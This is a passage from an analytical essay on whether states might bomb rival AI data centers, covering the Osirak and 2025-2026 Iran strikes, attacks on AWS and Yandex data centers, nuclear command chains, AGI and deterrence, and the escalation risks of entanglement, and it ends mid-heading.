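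Iraq could still have retaliated, but it did not. It had been fighting Iran since September 1980, its missiles could not yet reach Israel, and an air attack would have risked a second war. Israel could therefore expect little retaliation and had little need to disarm Iraq.

The delay is harder to judge. Iraq never replaced the reactor, so it lost that route to plutonium. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. The program had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

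If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid delayed one possible path to a bomb by years but made Iraq more determined to find another. Because a strike can increase the danger it was meant to reduce, *a* in the decision rule could be very small or even negative. A government that lost a commercial AI data center might similarly take over the project, move it underground and stop admitting foreign inspectors.

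### Iran, June 2025

Iran, unlike Iraq, retaliated immediately. Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 the United States attacked the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so losing its centrifuges did not weaken its ability to retaliate. By Israeli counts, it fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones at Israel during the twelve-day war. Iran's attacks killed about 30 people.

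Israel had tried to limit that response by also bombing missile launchers and stockpiles and killing senior commanders. It claimed to have disabled about half of Iran's launchers. These attacks raised *d*, unlike those on the enrichment plants. A state that bombed data centers might likewise want to attack missiles or air bases at the same time, and the victim might then have trouble telling a limited denial strike from the start of a disarming one.

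Iran's response to the United States was much smaller. On June 23 it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and nobody was hurt. A ceasefire followed the next day. Iran had many more missiles that could reach American bases, so the United States suffered only a small part of the full damage, *C*. An American planner might conclude that a victim with plenty of surviving weapons will hold back. But Iran had strong reasons to avoid a longer war with a far more powerful country, and China would be in a different position.

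Estimates of the delay varied. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

Part of the uncertainty was that inspectors could not verify the location of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium after the attacks. It was enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The plants that produced it were large, expensive and fixed in place, but the uranium was small enough to move. A training cluster and a model's weights differ in much the same way, and weights are even harder to eliminate because their owner can make copies.

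By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. A striker that gains only a delay may have to attack repeatedly and face retaliation each time. If the striker in the earlier example needed two attacks to avert half the feared loss, with the same overall chance of success, the harm it should expect to suffer would double to 90. The campaign would then be worth starting only if the striker feared a loss of at least 300, rather than 150.

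## Data centers bombed in 2026: damage, recovery and the victims' power to fight on

Until 2026, the closest precedents for a strike on AI compute were strikes on reactors and centrifuge plants. Early in the new war with Iran that year, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf region, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine began bombing each other's data centers. The companies have since published a fair amount about the computing they lost, but much less is public about whether the strikes reduced anyone's ability to fight.

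### Iran's drones and Amazon's cloud

Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense think tank. According to a 2026 Georgia Tech article, this was the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime, though Iran may not have meant to hit the one in Bahrain.

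The attacks interrupted banking, payments and other digital services in the UAE and the wider region. AWS told its customers to activate their disaster recovery plans and move their work to other parts of the world. Governments also had reason to worry, because AWS's publications suggest that Bahrain had moved about 85 percent of its government data to the company's local sites since 2019, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*.

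Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it struck the data centers to identify the role of such facilities in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings, so it could not have counted on weakening those forces. They suspect that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Georgia Tech's article suggests that Iran may have struck the data centers simply because they were easy to hit, and notes that the four hits on them were a small share of the strikes that reached civilian targets in the two countries.

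Another attack followed on March 11, when a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. On March 31 Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, and Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

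In September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the facilities. It also reported that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

The loss looks larger in *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from Meduza, a Russian news site in exile. AWS divides each region into availability zones, sets of data centers with separate power and networks, so that a failure in one should not spread to the others. By Meduza's account of the September statement, AWS had permanently lost the customer data in one of its UAE zones and in every zone in Bahrain, and was still trying to recover data in two more UAE zones. A customer in Bahrain would have lost data even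 with copies in a second zone there.

### Kyiv's data centers, then Yandex's

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecom sites in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the fighting, thought Moscow was looking for another way to win because its 2026 offensives had failed, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Strikes on September 23 disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in Kyiv. Over the next two days, Russian attacks destroyed a data center that housed equipment belonging to the hosting company MiroHost and damaged several other providers' data centers.

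Like Iran, Russia claimed a military purpose. Its Defense Ministry said data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces", and a day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", as Meduza reported in *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The general claim is plausible, since Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud. But Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks, though a Ukrainian official might say this even if they had.

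Ukraine struck back on October 8, mainly targeting Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine along with taxi, payment and delivery services and a large cloud business. Kyiv described the attacks on Yandex as a response to the Russian ones.

| Date | Site | Owner | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Shut down; housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules completely disabled |
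| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Shut down; housed the third supercomputer |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Hit while still under construction; owner disclosed little |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Owner disclosed little |

Yandex coped with the first strike fairly well by moving work to its other sites, though its network connectivity fell to around 70 percent of normal, as Antoniuk reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). The company had six main data centers and regularly practiced for losing one, but it had not practiced for losing three in four days. After the third strike, its cloud ran out of spare capacity and went into emergency mode, and Yandex advised customers to rent servers from its competitors.

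Because Yandex had reserve capacity, the damage did not rise in proportion to the number of sites destroyed, and the formula for *d* leaves this out. An attacker may achieve very little by destroying one site but cause a national crisis by destroying three.

The outage also took down banks, retailers and news sites that stored their data with Yandex, and some people could not access the money in their Yandex accounts. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists an airport and a glucose-monitoring service for people with diabetes among those affected, and describes failed taxi and food orders as far away as Kyrgyzstan. Arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings.

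### How a small warhead shuts down a large site

A Shahed-type drone carries far too little explosive to flatten a large data center, but ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that a drone with a relatively light load can do lasting damage. Servers need constant electricity and cooling, and hundreds or thousands of them share the same transformers, cables and fans, so breaking that equipment can stop machines that the explosion never reached.

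AWS reported that the Iranian strikes had damaged the structure of its buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

Smoke can be even worse for a building cooled with outside air, as Yandex's are, because fans draw the air in through filters and blow it through the server racks. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), first published by T-invariant, computing specialists explained that soot in this air can cause short circuits. Carbon conducts electricity, and a few particles can bridge the narrow gaps between the metal tracks on a circuit board. Combustion products can also corrode the connectors. Liquid cooling offers better protection, but Yandex had only begun to introduce it that summer.

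Replacing burned equipment may take longer than repairing the building. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy because of export controls. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that delivering replacement equipment for the three sites could take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The specialists in T-invariant's article thought replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

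Those specialists were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, and their article concluded that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers. On October 26 Yandex announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), the machines were not yet back online, but Yandex planned to keep using them to train language models.

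Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses. But if its statement is accurate, outside experts badly misjudged the damage to Russia's best-known AI training machines, even though they knew which buildings Ukraine had hit and how the cooling worked. An attacker that relied on a similar assessment might believe it had set a rival back by years when the actual delay was a few months.

The move also shows that compute is not an entirely fixed target. Ten days before Yandex's announcement, the Council on Foreign Relations had contrasted data centers, which can't move when threatened, with B-1 bombers that the United States had just flown out of Britain. The buildings stayed put, but the most valuable contents of two of them were removed within about two and a half weeks. That is too slow to escape a surprise attack, and moving an American campus with hundreds of thousands of chips would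 be a much larger job. But an attacker that wants to destroy the chips, and not just switch them off, may need to strike again before the owner removes them.

### What the owners recovered

Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On November 10 it reported that it had recovered 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. The remaining 2.84 percent is permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had kept no backups on the platform. Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing, The Moscow Times reported in *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). By December 2 Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files in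 its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

These figures cover services and data, which can be restored long before the lost capacity is. A company can run its essential functions on fewer machines by delaying less urgent work and renting space elsewhere. Most of the experts in the Associated Press story expected repairs to take months, if not years, and Yandex has announced nothing since then that contradicts that estimate for the buildings.

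Ukraine's losses were milder, and the Associated Press attributes part of the difference to where each country keeps its data. Ukraine has stored critical data on servers in friendly European countries, which Russia cannot bomb without attacking another country, possibly a NATO member. Russia requires companies to store data in Russia, which makes its digital infrastructure easier to knock out, according to Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group.

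The rule seems to have caused Russia more delay than data loss. Yandex eventually recovered nearly everything, but in the meantime its customers mostly had to compete for space at a handful of Russian providers, whereas AWS customers in the Gulf could restart on another continent.

Dependence on a single provider mattered at least as much as geography. So many Russian companies relied on Yandex that three strikes could disrupt much of the country's internet. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, and even those that Russia hit often had backups elsewhere. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on its Kyiv data center. Cosmonova had to shut down its data center, which interrupted several television channels, but it had preserved its customers' data in other locations.

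Yandex has since moved closer to the Ukrainian model, but within Russia. It is spreading its cloud over new, separate sites in the regions and has turned on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). It is keeping the new locations secret, Tom's Hardware reported in *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A second campaign against Yandex would therefore probably achieve less per drone than the first.

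### Whether the victims fought any less

American forces probably kept little important data at the Gulf sites. According to legal analysts cited in Georgia Tech's article, the United States requires cloud companies to store government and military data on American soil or at its own military bases, and moving it to Amazon's Gulf sites would have required special permission. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though the damaged buildings could have held contractors' data or other non-operational material.

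The US military relied on Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis and operational support during the war, but those requests usually go to a secure AWS cloud for secret government data. In the formula, *e*, the share of American forces' effect that depends on compute, may have been substantial, while *c*, the share of that compute that Iran destroyed, was close to zero.

Neither AWS nor the Pentagon would tell DefenseScoop whether the three sites had handled any military work, so a small military loss could have gone unreported, though a large one would have been hard to hide. American and Israeli aircraft kept attacking Iran's missile force for weeks after March 1, and the disruption RUSI describes affected banks, businesses and consumers.

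Ukraine's ability to retaliate is easier to track because Russia's Defense Ministry announces daily how many Ukrainian drones it has shot down. Kommersant's *В октябре над Россией сбили рекордное число дронов* (2026) gives the totals for August and September. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that compiles both sides' daily figures, gives the totals for October and November.

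| Month in 2026 | Ukrainian drones Russia says it shot down | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| August | 18,200 | 587 |
| September | 14,700 | 490 |
| October | 19,105 | 616 |
| November | 15,848 | 528 |

The September fall does not fit the timing of Russia's campaign against data centers, which began only in the middle of that month. Russia reported shooting down 1,110 drones on the night of September 20 alone. October, the first full month after the campaign began, set a monthly record. The total fell again in November, but that month included the largest single night so far, with 1,441 drones.

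These data are poor, because Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated and a count of drones shot down can rise when air defenses improve as well as when more drones arrive. But evidence from the ground supports the same conclusion. *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, found that Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on Russian oil and gas that month and that they affected around 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. The five October strikes on data centers also show that Ukraine could still reach targets deep inside Russia.

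Russia also kept firing. Owl Insight, using Ukrainian Air Force reports, counts 6,421 drones in Russia's night attacks in November, up from 5,984 in October. The daily average rose about 11 percent, from 193 to 214. October is an imperfect baseline because the first strike on Yandex came a week into the month, but all of November came after the last of the five strikes.

Other counts suggest something similar, though they can't be compared precisely. Ukraine's defense minister said that Russia launched fewer than 300 jet-powered drones a month at the start of the year and more than 4,000 in October, according to 24 Kanal's *Понад 4 тисячі дронів і 153 ракети* (2026). Owl Insight counted 2,809 jet-powered drones in November, but it included only night attacks, so the lower figure doesn't prove a decline. President Zelensky said that Russia used more than 3,500 drones, bombs and missiles in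 the last week of November, according to Hyatt's *Russia attacked Ukraine with over 3,500 drones, bombs, missiles in past week* (2026). On December 1, Russia fired 40 missiles and more than 100 drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force confirms 23 cruise missiles neutralized* (2026).

These figures are good evidence that Russia's ability to retaliate did not collapse, but very weak evidence about any smaller loss. Russia was already increasing its attacks before winter, while Ukraine was short of American interceptors. If Russia would otherwise have raised its nightly launches by 20 percent, the actual rise of 11 percent would mean a loss of about 8 percent, which is more than the 4.5 percent that the hypothetical country lost in the earlier calculation of *d*.

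Launch counts also measure only volume. An army that lost the software it uses to choose targets could launch as many drones as before but send them to less important places. Checking for that would require comparing what the drones hit, and how accurately, before and after the strikes on the data centers.

The only specific claim that the attacks damaged a Russian government activity concerns online propaganda. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 percent of its usual level after the attacks on Yandex, and Zelensky said that social media had less hatred and fewer provocations as a result. Others soon disputed that the attacks caused the drop. If they did, that would fit the formula, since bots depend on servers far more than missiles do.

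### What kind of test these wars provide

These cases are better evidence of what a victim can do than of what it would choose to do, because all of the governments were already at war when their data centers, or their partners', were bombed. None of them had to decide in a peacetime crisis whether the loss of some computers was worth a war. Their forces were also on alert, and Russia and Ukraine had spent years learning to operate under bombardment.

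No one outside the companies and armed forces knows how much military work the sites handled. Cloud companies do not publish client lists or say where they put each client's work, and they can move it between regions. RUSI's analysts raise this as a problem for the law on such targets, because an attacker cannot reliably tell whether the enemy's forces use a building. The same uncertainty makes *d* hard to estimate. Russian missile launches may have held up because Russia's forces had good backups, or because they never used Yandex. Only the first explanation would reassure an army that does depend on commercial data centers.

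Nobody has yet bombed a leading AI power at home, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Amazon is an American company, but its damaged buildings were in the Gulf, and the US military keeps its sensitive data elsewhere. Russia was hit at home, but it is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, according to a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. The council expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. A country whose forces relied more heavily on AI could lose more than Russia did from the same number of hits.

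Even so, Ukraine put the machines Russia used to train its language models out of service for at least two weeks, though all of Russia's nuclear weapons remained available to it throughout.

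## Nuclear forces after a strike on AI compute

The disarming share, *d*, depends mainly on whether a nuclear power's crews could still fire their weapons after losing the data centers. Bombing the data centers could stop them only by breaking the chain of sensors, officials, radios and cables that leads from a warning to a launch.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, about 1,770 of them deployed. China has about 620 and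 keeps nearly all of them in storage.

### From warning to launch in the United States

American officials call the chain nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It has more than 250 components, from infrared satellites to simple phone lines, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Cortino and Murphy, 2026).

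The chain begins with satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes. Radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then track the missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the warning system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, which makes it less likely that a faulty sensor will be mistaken for an attack. Combining the data takes computers but not AI. By the late 1950s the United States already had a computer network linking its warning systems to the centers that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

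Early warning also matters less after a strike on data centers than in a nuclear attack. The president needs it mainly to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. If the enemy has launched strikes only on data centers, those missiles will still be intact the next day.

The president would consult advisers about a response through a command center in the Pentagon. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has another center in Omaha, and specially equipped aircraft can take over if the ground centers are lost. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Losing that AI might slow the staff down, but the president could still choose from existing plans.

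The order then travels to silos, bombers and submarines over land lines, undersea cables, satellites and radio, with Navy aircraft relaying it to the submarines. A strike on data centers is most likely to do accidental damage at this step, because the network uses some commercial infrastructure. An attacker who cut the cables or power lines around a campus might cut a military connection too. Experts question whether all these links would survive a nuclear war, but losing a few cables near a few campuses would do much less damage.

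Crews launch nuclear weapons with equipment at the silo field or on board the submarine or aircraft. Long-range missiles use microprocessors for guidance, but Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that such missiles can work with 1950s technology.

The age of the system is another reason to think that *e*, the fraction of a force's effect that depends on compute, is close to zero for American nuclear weapons. The last major upgrade was in the 1980s, and launches of the newer satellites began in 2010 and 2011. Large AI data centers did not exist yet, so nobody could have designed this equipment to depend on them.

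The Pentagon's new nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems may depend more on commercial computing than the ones they replace. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on NC3 from 2025 through 2034. Cortino and Murphy report that the new communications will rely on internet-like networks and digital services, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon wants to use more commercial systems. AI already contributes to many countries' nuclear command systems, according to Kristensen and Korda, though analysts assume it mostly does supporting work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and monitoring forces. A submarine that lost its maintenance software could still fire its missiles that day but might have more trouble staying at sea for the next six months.

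None of these accounts mentions a step in an American launch that needs a commercial cloud or an AI data center. That is some evidence that no such step exists, but governments keep the details of these systems secret, and the Pentagon would have an obvious reason to hide an embarrassing dependence.

### China's longer chain

Much less is public about China. In an April 2026 report, the Chinese government described its nuclear command as highly centralized and "lean and efficient". It said the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, raises the alert level when China is under nuclear threat. The report did not describe the computers or networks that carry the commission's orders.

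*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on satellite images, Chinese military writings, Pentagon reports and private conversations with officials. Analysts describe six stages of alert, starting with day-to-day readiness. The missile bases then speed up their preparations and move to maximum readiness. Next, designated commanders receive authority to launch, which they can use only after a formal order arrives. A preparatory order sets when mobile launchers enter their launch sites, and the commission finally sends the order to fire.

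Before China can launch, soldiers must also fit warheads to the missiles. China keeps most of its warheads at regional sites and in a central store in the Qinling mountains, and special units move them to the missile brigades by road and rail. China therefore has to complete more steps than the United States before launching, and send more messages that an attacker could interrupt. But these steps depend mainly on working communications, trucks and trained crews, and a language model would help little with fitting the warheads.

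China appears to be building a faster option. The Pentagon believes that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes, and that ground radars then confirm the alert. The number of satellites is uncertain. Kristensen and Korda cite the Pentagon for at least three, while Kristensen and colleagues cite it for a likely five. It is not publicly known where China processes the data, so outsiders can't rule out that some of it passes through a site that also does AI work.

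Much of the force could survive without this warning. China can hide mobile launchers in tunnels across large mountainous areas, and Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent all retaliation. Crews also train to keep working after losses, with launcher drivers learning to fire the missile. In a 2021 exercise, a battalion told it would be destroyed in five minutes launched on the spot instead of evacuating. The report of the exercise did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear.

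China is less able than the United States to rely on its submarines for retaliation. China has six missile submarines, and satellite images from March 8, 2026 showed four at their base and two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol that day. If a crisis had started then, China would have depended on its land-based missiles and a small number of bombers.

Chinese nuclear forces might secretly depend on AI compute to some degree, but an attacker would be foolish to count on it.

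### Compute that helps a country strike first

AI might matter more for attacking nuclear weapons than for firing them. A country could use it to search sensor data for submarines and mobile launchers, which would help it destroy an enemy's weapons, or to guide missile defenses against any that survived. Bombing the compute would then reduce the victim's ability to disarm its rival or limit the damage of a war, but would leave the victim's own missiles as ready as before.

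Suppose countries A and B each have 100 warheads that can reach the other, and B uses large data centers for tracking and missile defense. The numbers below are invented.

| | B's data centers working | After A destroys them |
|---|---|---|
| A's warheads that B could destroy by striking first | 80 | 50 |
| Surviving warheads that B could intercept | 10 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| A's warheads that would hit B | 10 | 40 |
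| B's warheads available for retaliation | 100 | 100 |

If A bombed the data centers, A would be harder to disarm, and B would have to fear four times as much retaliation after launching a nuclear first strike. But B would not be disarmed. It could still fire all 100 of its warheads, so *d* would be zero.

That might make both countries safer if the data centers simply vanished. In a crisis, though, B knows that it may lose its advantage overnight. It can expect 10 warheads in return if it strikes first while the data centers work, and 40 if it waits until they are gone. A therefore has a reason to bomb the data centers early, and B has a reason to launch before that happens. The pressure Schelling described can appear even though bombing the data centers would not destroy any of B's weapons.

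The effect of a strike on AI compute on a rival's nuclear forces is mostly hypothetical for now. Analysts do not think targeting is among AI's main uses in nuclear command. A tracking program might need a large cluster for training but far fewer chips to run, and the military could keep those chips at its own bases. Missile defenses have only minutes to work, which is a good reason to put their computers close to the radars.

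### Would AGI make arsenals vulnerable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to threaten nuclear arsenals. He has argued that it could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A government that believed this could see a rival's data centers as a threat to its own arsenal long before they contributed to any attack.

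Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue in Lawfare that people who worry about who will win the AGI race should first ask how AGI would affect nuclear deterrence. In their view, if deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, because the losers can still threaten the winner with destruction. If it does not survive, everyone is in danger no matter who wins, because the losers will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

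It is uncertain whether nuclear arsenals would withstand an attack aided by AI, but there are several reasons to think they could. Nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. American weapons are spread over silos, bombers and submarines. AI can improve the analysis of underwater sound, but churning seawater physically limits how much information that sound can carry about a submarine's engine.

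Governments could also adapt. The United States could let more people order a launch, in case an AI-guided drone killed the president. A country could build a "dead hand" that fires its arsenal automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

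If a dead hand's stop signal passed through a data center, bombing that data center could cause a launch instead of preventing it. The launch would still depend on compute, but in the opposite direction from the dependence that *d* measures.

One weakness in the argument is the assumption that deterrence is either intact or broken. A country whose arsenal lost half its survivability could still deter a deliberate attack but become much quicker to fire in a crisis. China, with noisy submarines and far fewer warheads, could reach that point well before the United States. The threat of nuclear winter is also hard to believe as a response to anything short of national extinction, because the country making it would be among the first to suffer.

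Goldstein and Salib also think a country with AGI could start proxy wars "with impunity", since its rivals would not risk nuclear war over places that matter less to them. An essay by James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war was discussed earlier, gives a reason to doubt this. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome. By this reasoning, a country with AGI could safely start wars only where its rivals cared little.

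Fearon is more confident than Goldstein and Salib that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. He argues that destroying every kind of weapon at once would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. Even an excellent AI could not give a leader reliable odds of success. The defender could complicate the attack with decoys and random movements, and Fearon cites RAND's Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Hacking the command system would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

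Missile defense faces similar obstacles. A country could respond to near-perfect defenses with maneuvering missiles and more decoys, or it could smuggle in small nuclear devices using the methods drug smugglers use.

This is a strong case against a perfect first strike, but a leader in a desperate crisis might settle for a partial one. Fearon concedes that AI could somewhat improve the odds of a successful first strike, and that the greater danger would then be mutual fear in a crisis rather than a cold-blooded plan. The argument also depends on the defender having time to adapt, but new submarines take many years to build, while software can improve in months. And if nobody can test a first strike, that might be little comfort to the defender, who cannot test whether its weapons would survive one.

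Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the same volume that leaders might act on a false belief anyway. He sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three kinds: protecting the project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, because hiding a data center to protect it makes it harder to convince a rival that nobody is using it to hunt submarines.

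Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in another of the essays that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. But such a state would usually have safer options, such as dispersing its launchers or building decoys, and bombing data centers would help only if the threat depended on them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable anyone's AI is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Racing governments have good reasons to keep secrets, however, and a faster race leaves less time to make arsenals more secure.

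### Entanglement

A strike on compute can also be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack. The strategist James Acton calls the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces and their support systems "entanglement." If a data center both trained commercial models and processed missile warnings, an enemy might bomb it to delay an AI project, and the victim might think the enemy was trying to keep it from detecting a missile attack.

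The evidence would partly justify that fear. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival is about to launch a nuclear attack. A rival with that plan would very likely hit the warning site first, say with a probability of 80 percent. A rival with no such plan might still hit it to slow down AI development, but it would have many other sites to choose from, so put that probability at 10 percent. After the site is hit, the chance of a nuclear attack becomes

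(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

In Schelling's model, if a surprise attack would disarm the victim almost completely (*h* = 0.9), waiting is the better choice only while the victim puts the chance of a nuclear attack below 10 percent. The bombing of one data center has raised the victim's estimate above that limit, although all its weapons are intact. If the data center had done only commercial work, a nuclear attacker would have had no special reason to hit it, and the estimate would have stayed near 2 percent. If most of the victim's missiles had been safe at sea, *h* might have been 0.2 and the limit 80 percent, so the victim could have waited to learn more.

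Losing the warning site adds to the pressure, because the victim might not see the next attack coming. It might send mobile launchers out of their garrisons, fit warheads to missiles or let commanders fire without further orders. In China, some of these steps would involve raising the alert level and moving warheads out of storage in convoys. The steps would protect the force, but they could look to the attacker like preparations for a nuclear launch. The attacker might then consider bombing the convoys, even if it had meant only to delay an AI project.

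The attacker's choice of weapon can cause the same confusion. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that an enemy could mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. The DF-26's range of about 4,000 kilometers is too short to reach a data center in Texas. American satellites and radars can track where a missile is going but can't detect what is inside it, so a conventional missile with enough range would look much like a nuclear one. Sabotage or smuggled drones would avoid this problem.

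Public sources do not show that any AI campus handles nuclear warning or command. But according to the Congressional Research Service, some American warning radars also serve missile defense, and the same hardened satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker who wanted only to weaken missile defenses might therefore damage the warning system. Pentagon officials have said an attack on nuclear command systems would be highly escalatory.

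China may see such an attack in the same way. Its policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use them after a conventional attack on the country's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks China might also consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its command system.

The simplest precaution is to keep nuclear warning and command out of AI data centers and to tell rivals so, though convincing them is harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Kreps and colleagues, argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems can be nearly identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes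 military AI recognizable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. They think companies would join to win government contracts and stay in profitable markets.

Distinct hardware would help a rival avoid hitting a warning site by mistake, but it would also make the site easier to target. The arrangement would be hard to police because a government could move warning software onto ordinary commercial chips within hours, and the building would look the same from above.

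## Conventional forces that rely on commercial cloud services

Armed forces have spent years moving work into commercial data centers, though these have no known role in launching nuclear weapons. A commercial cloud lets a customer rent computers in a provider's data centers and add more within minutes. Militaries use rented computers to track fuel and spare parts, search drone video and intercepted calls, choose targets, plan missions and give commanders a shared map of the battlefield. The fraction of a force's effect that depends on compute, *e*, is therefore higher for conventional forces than for nuclear ones. The size of the difference depends on what soldiers can still do by hand. The share of that compute a strike would remove, *c*, depends on where the computers are and how much spare capacity exists elsewhere.

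### What the Pentagon rents

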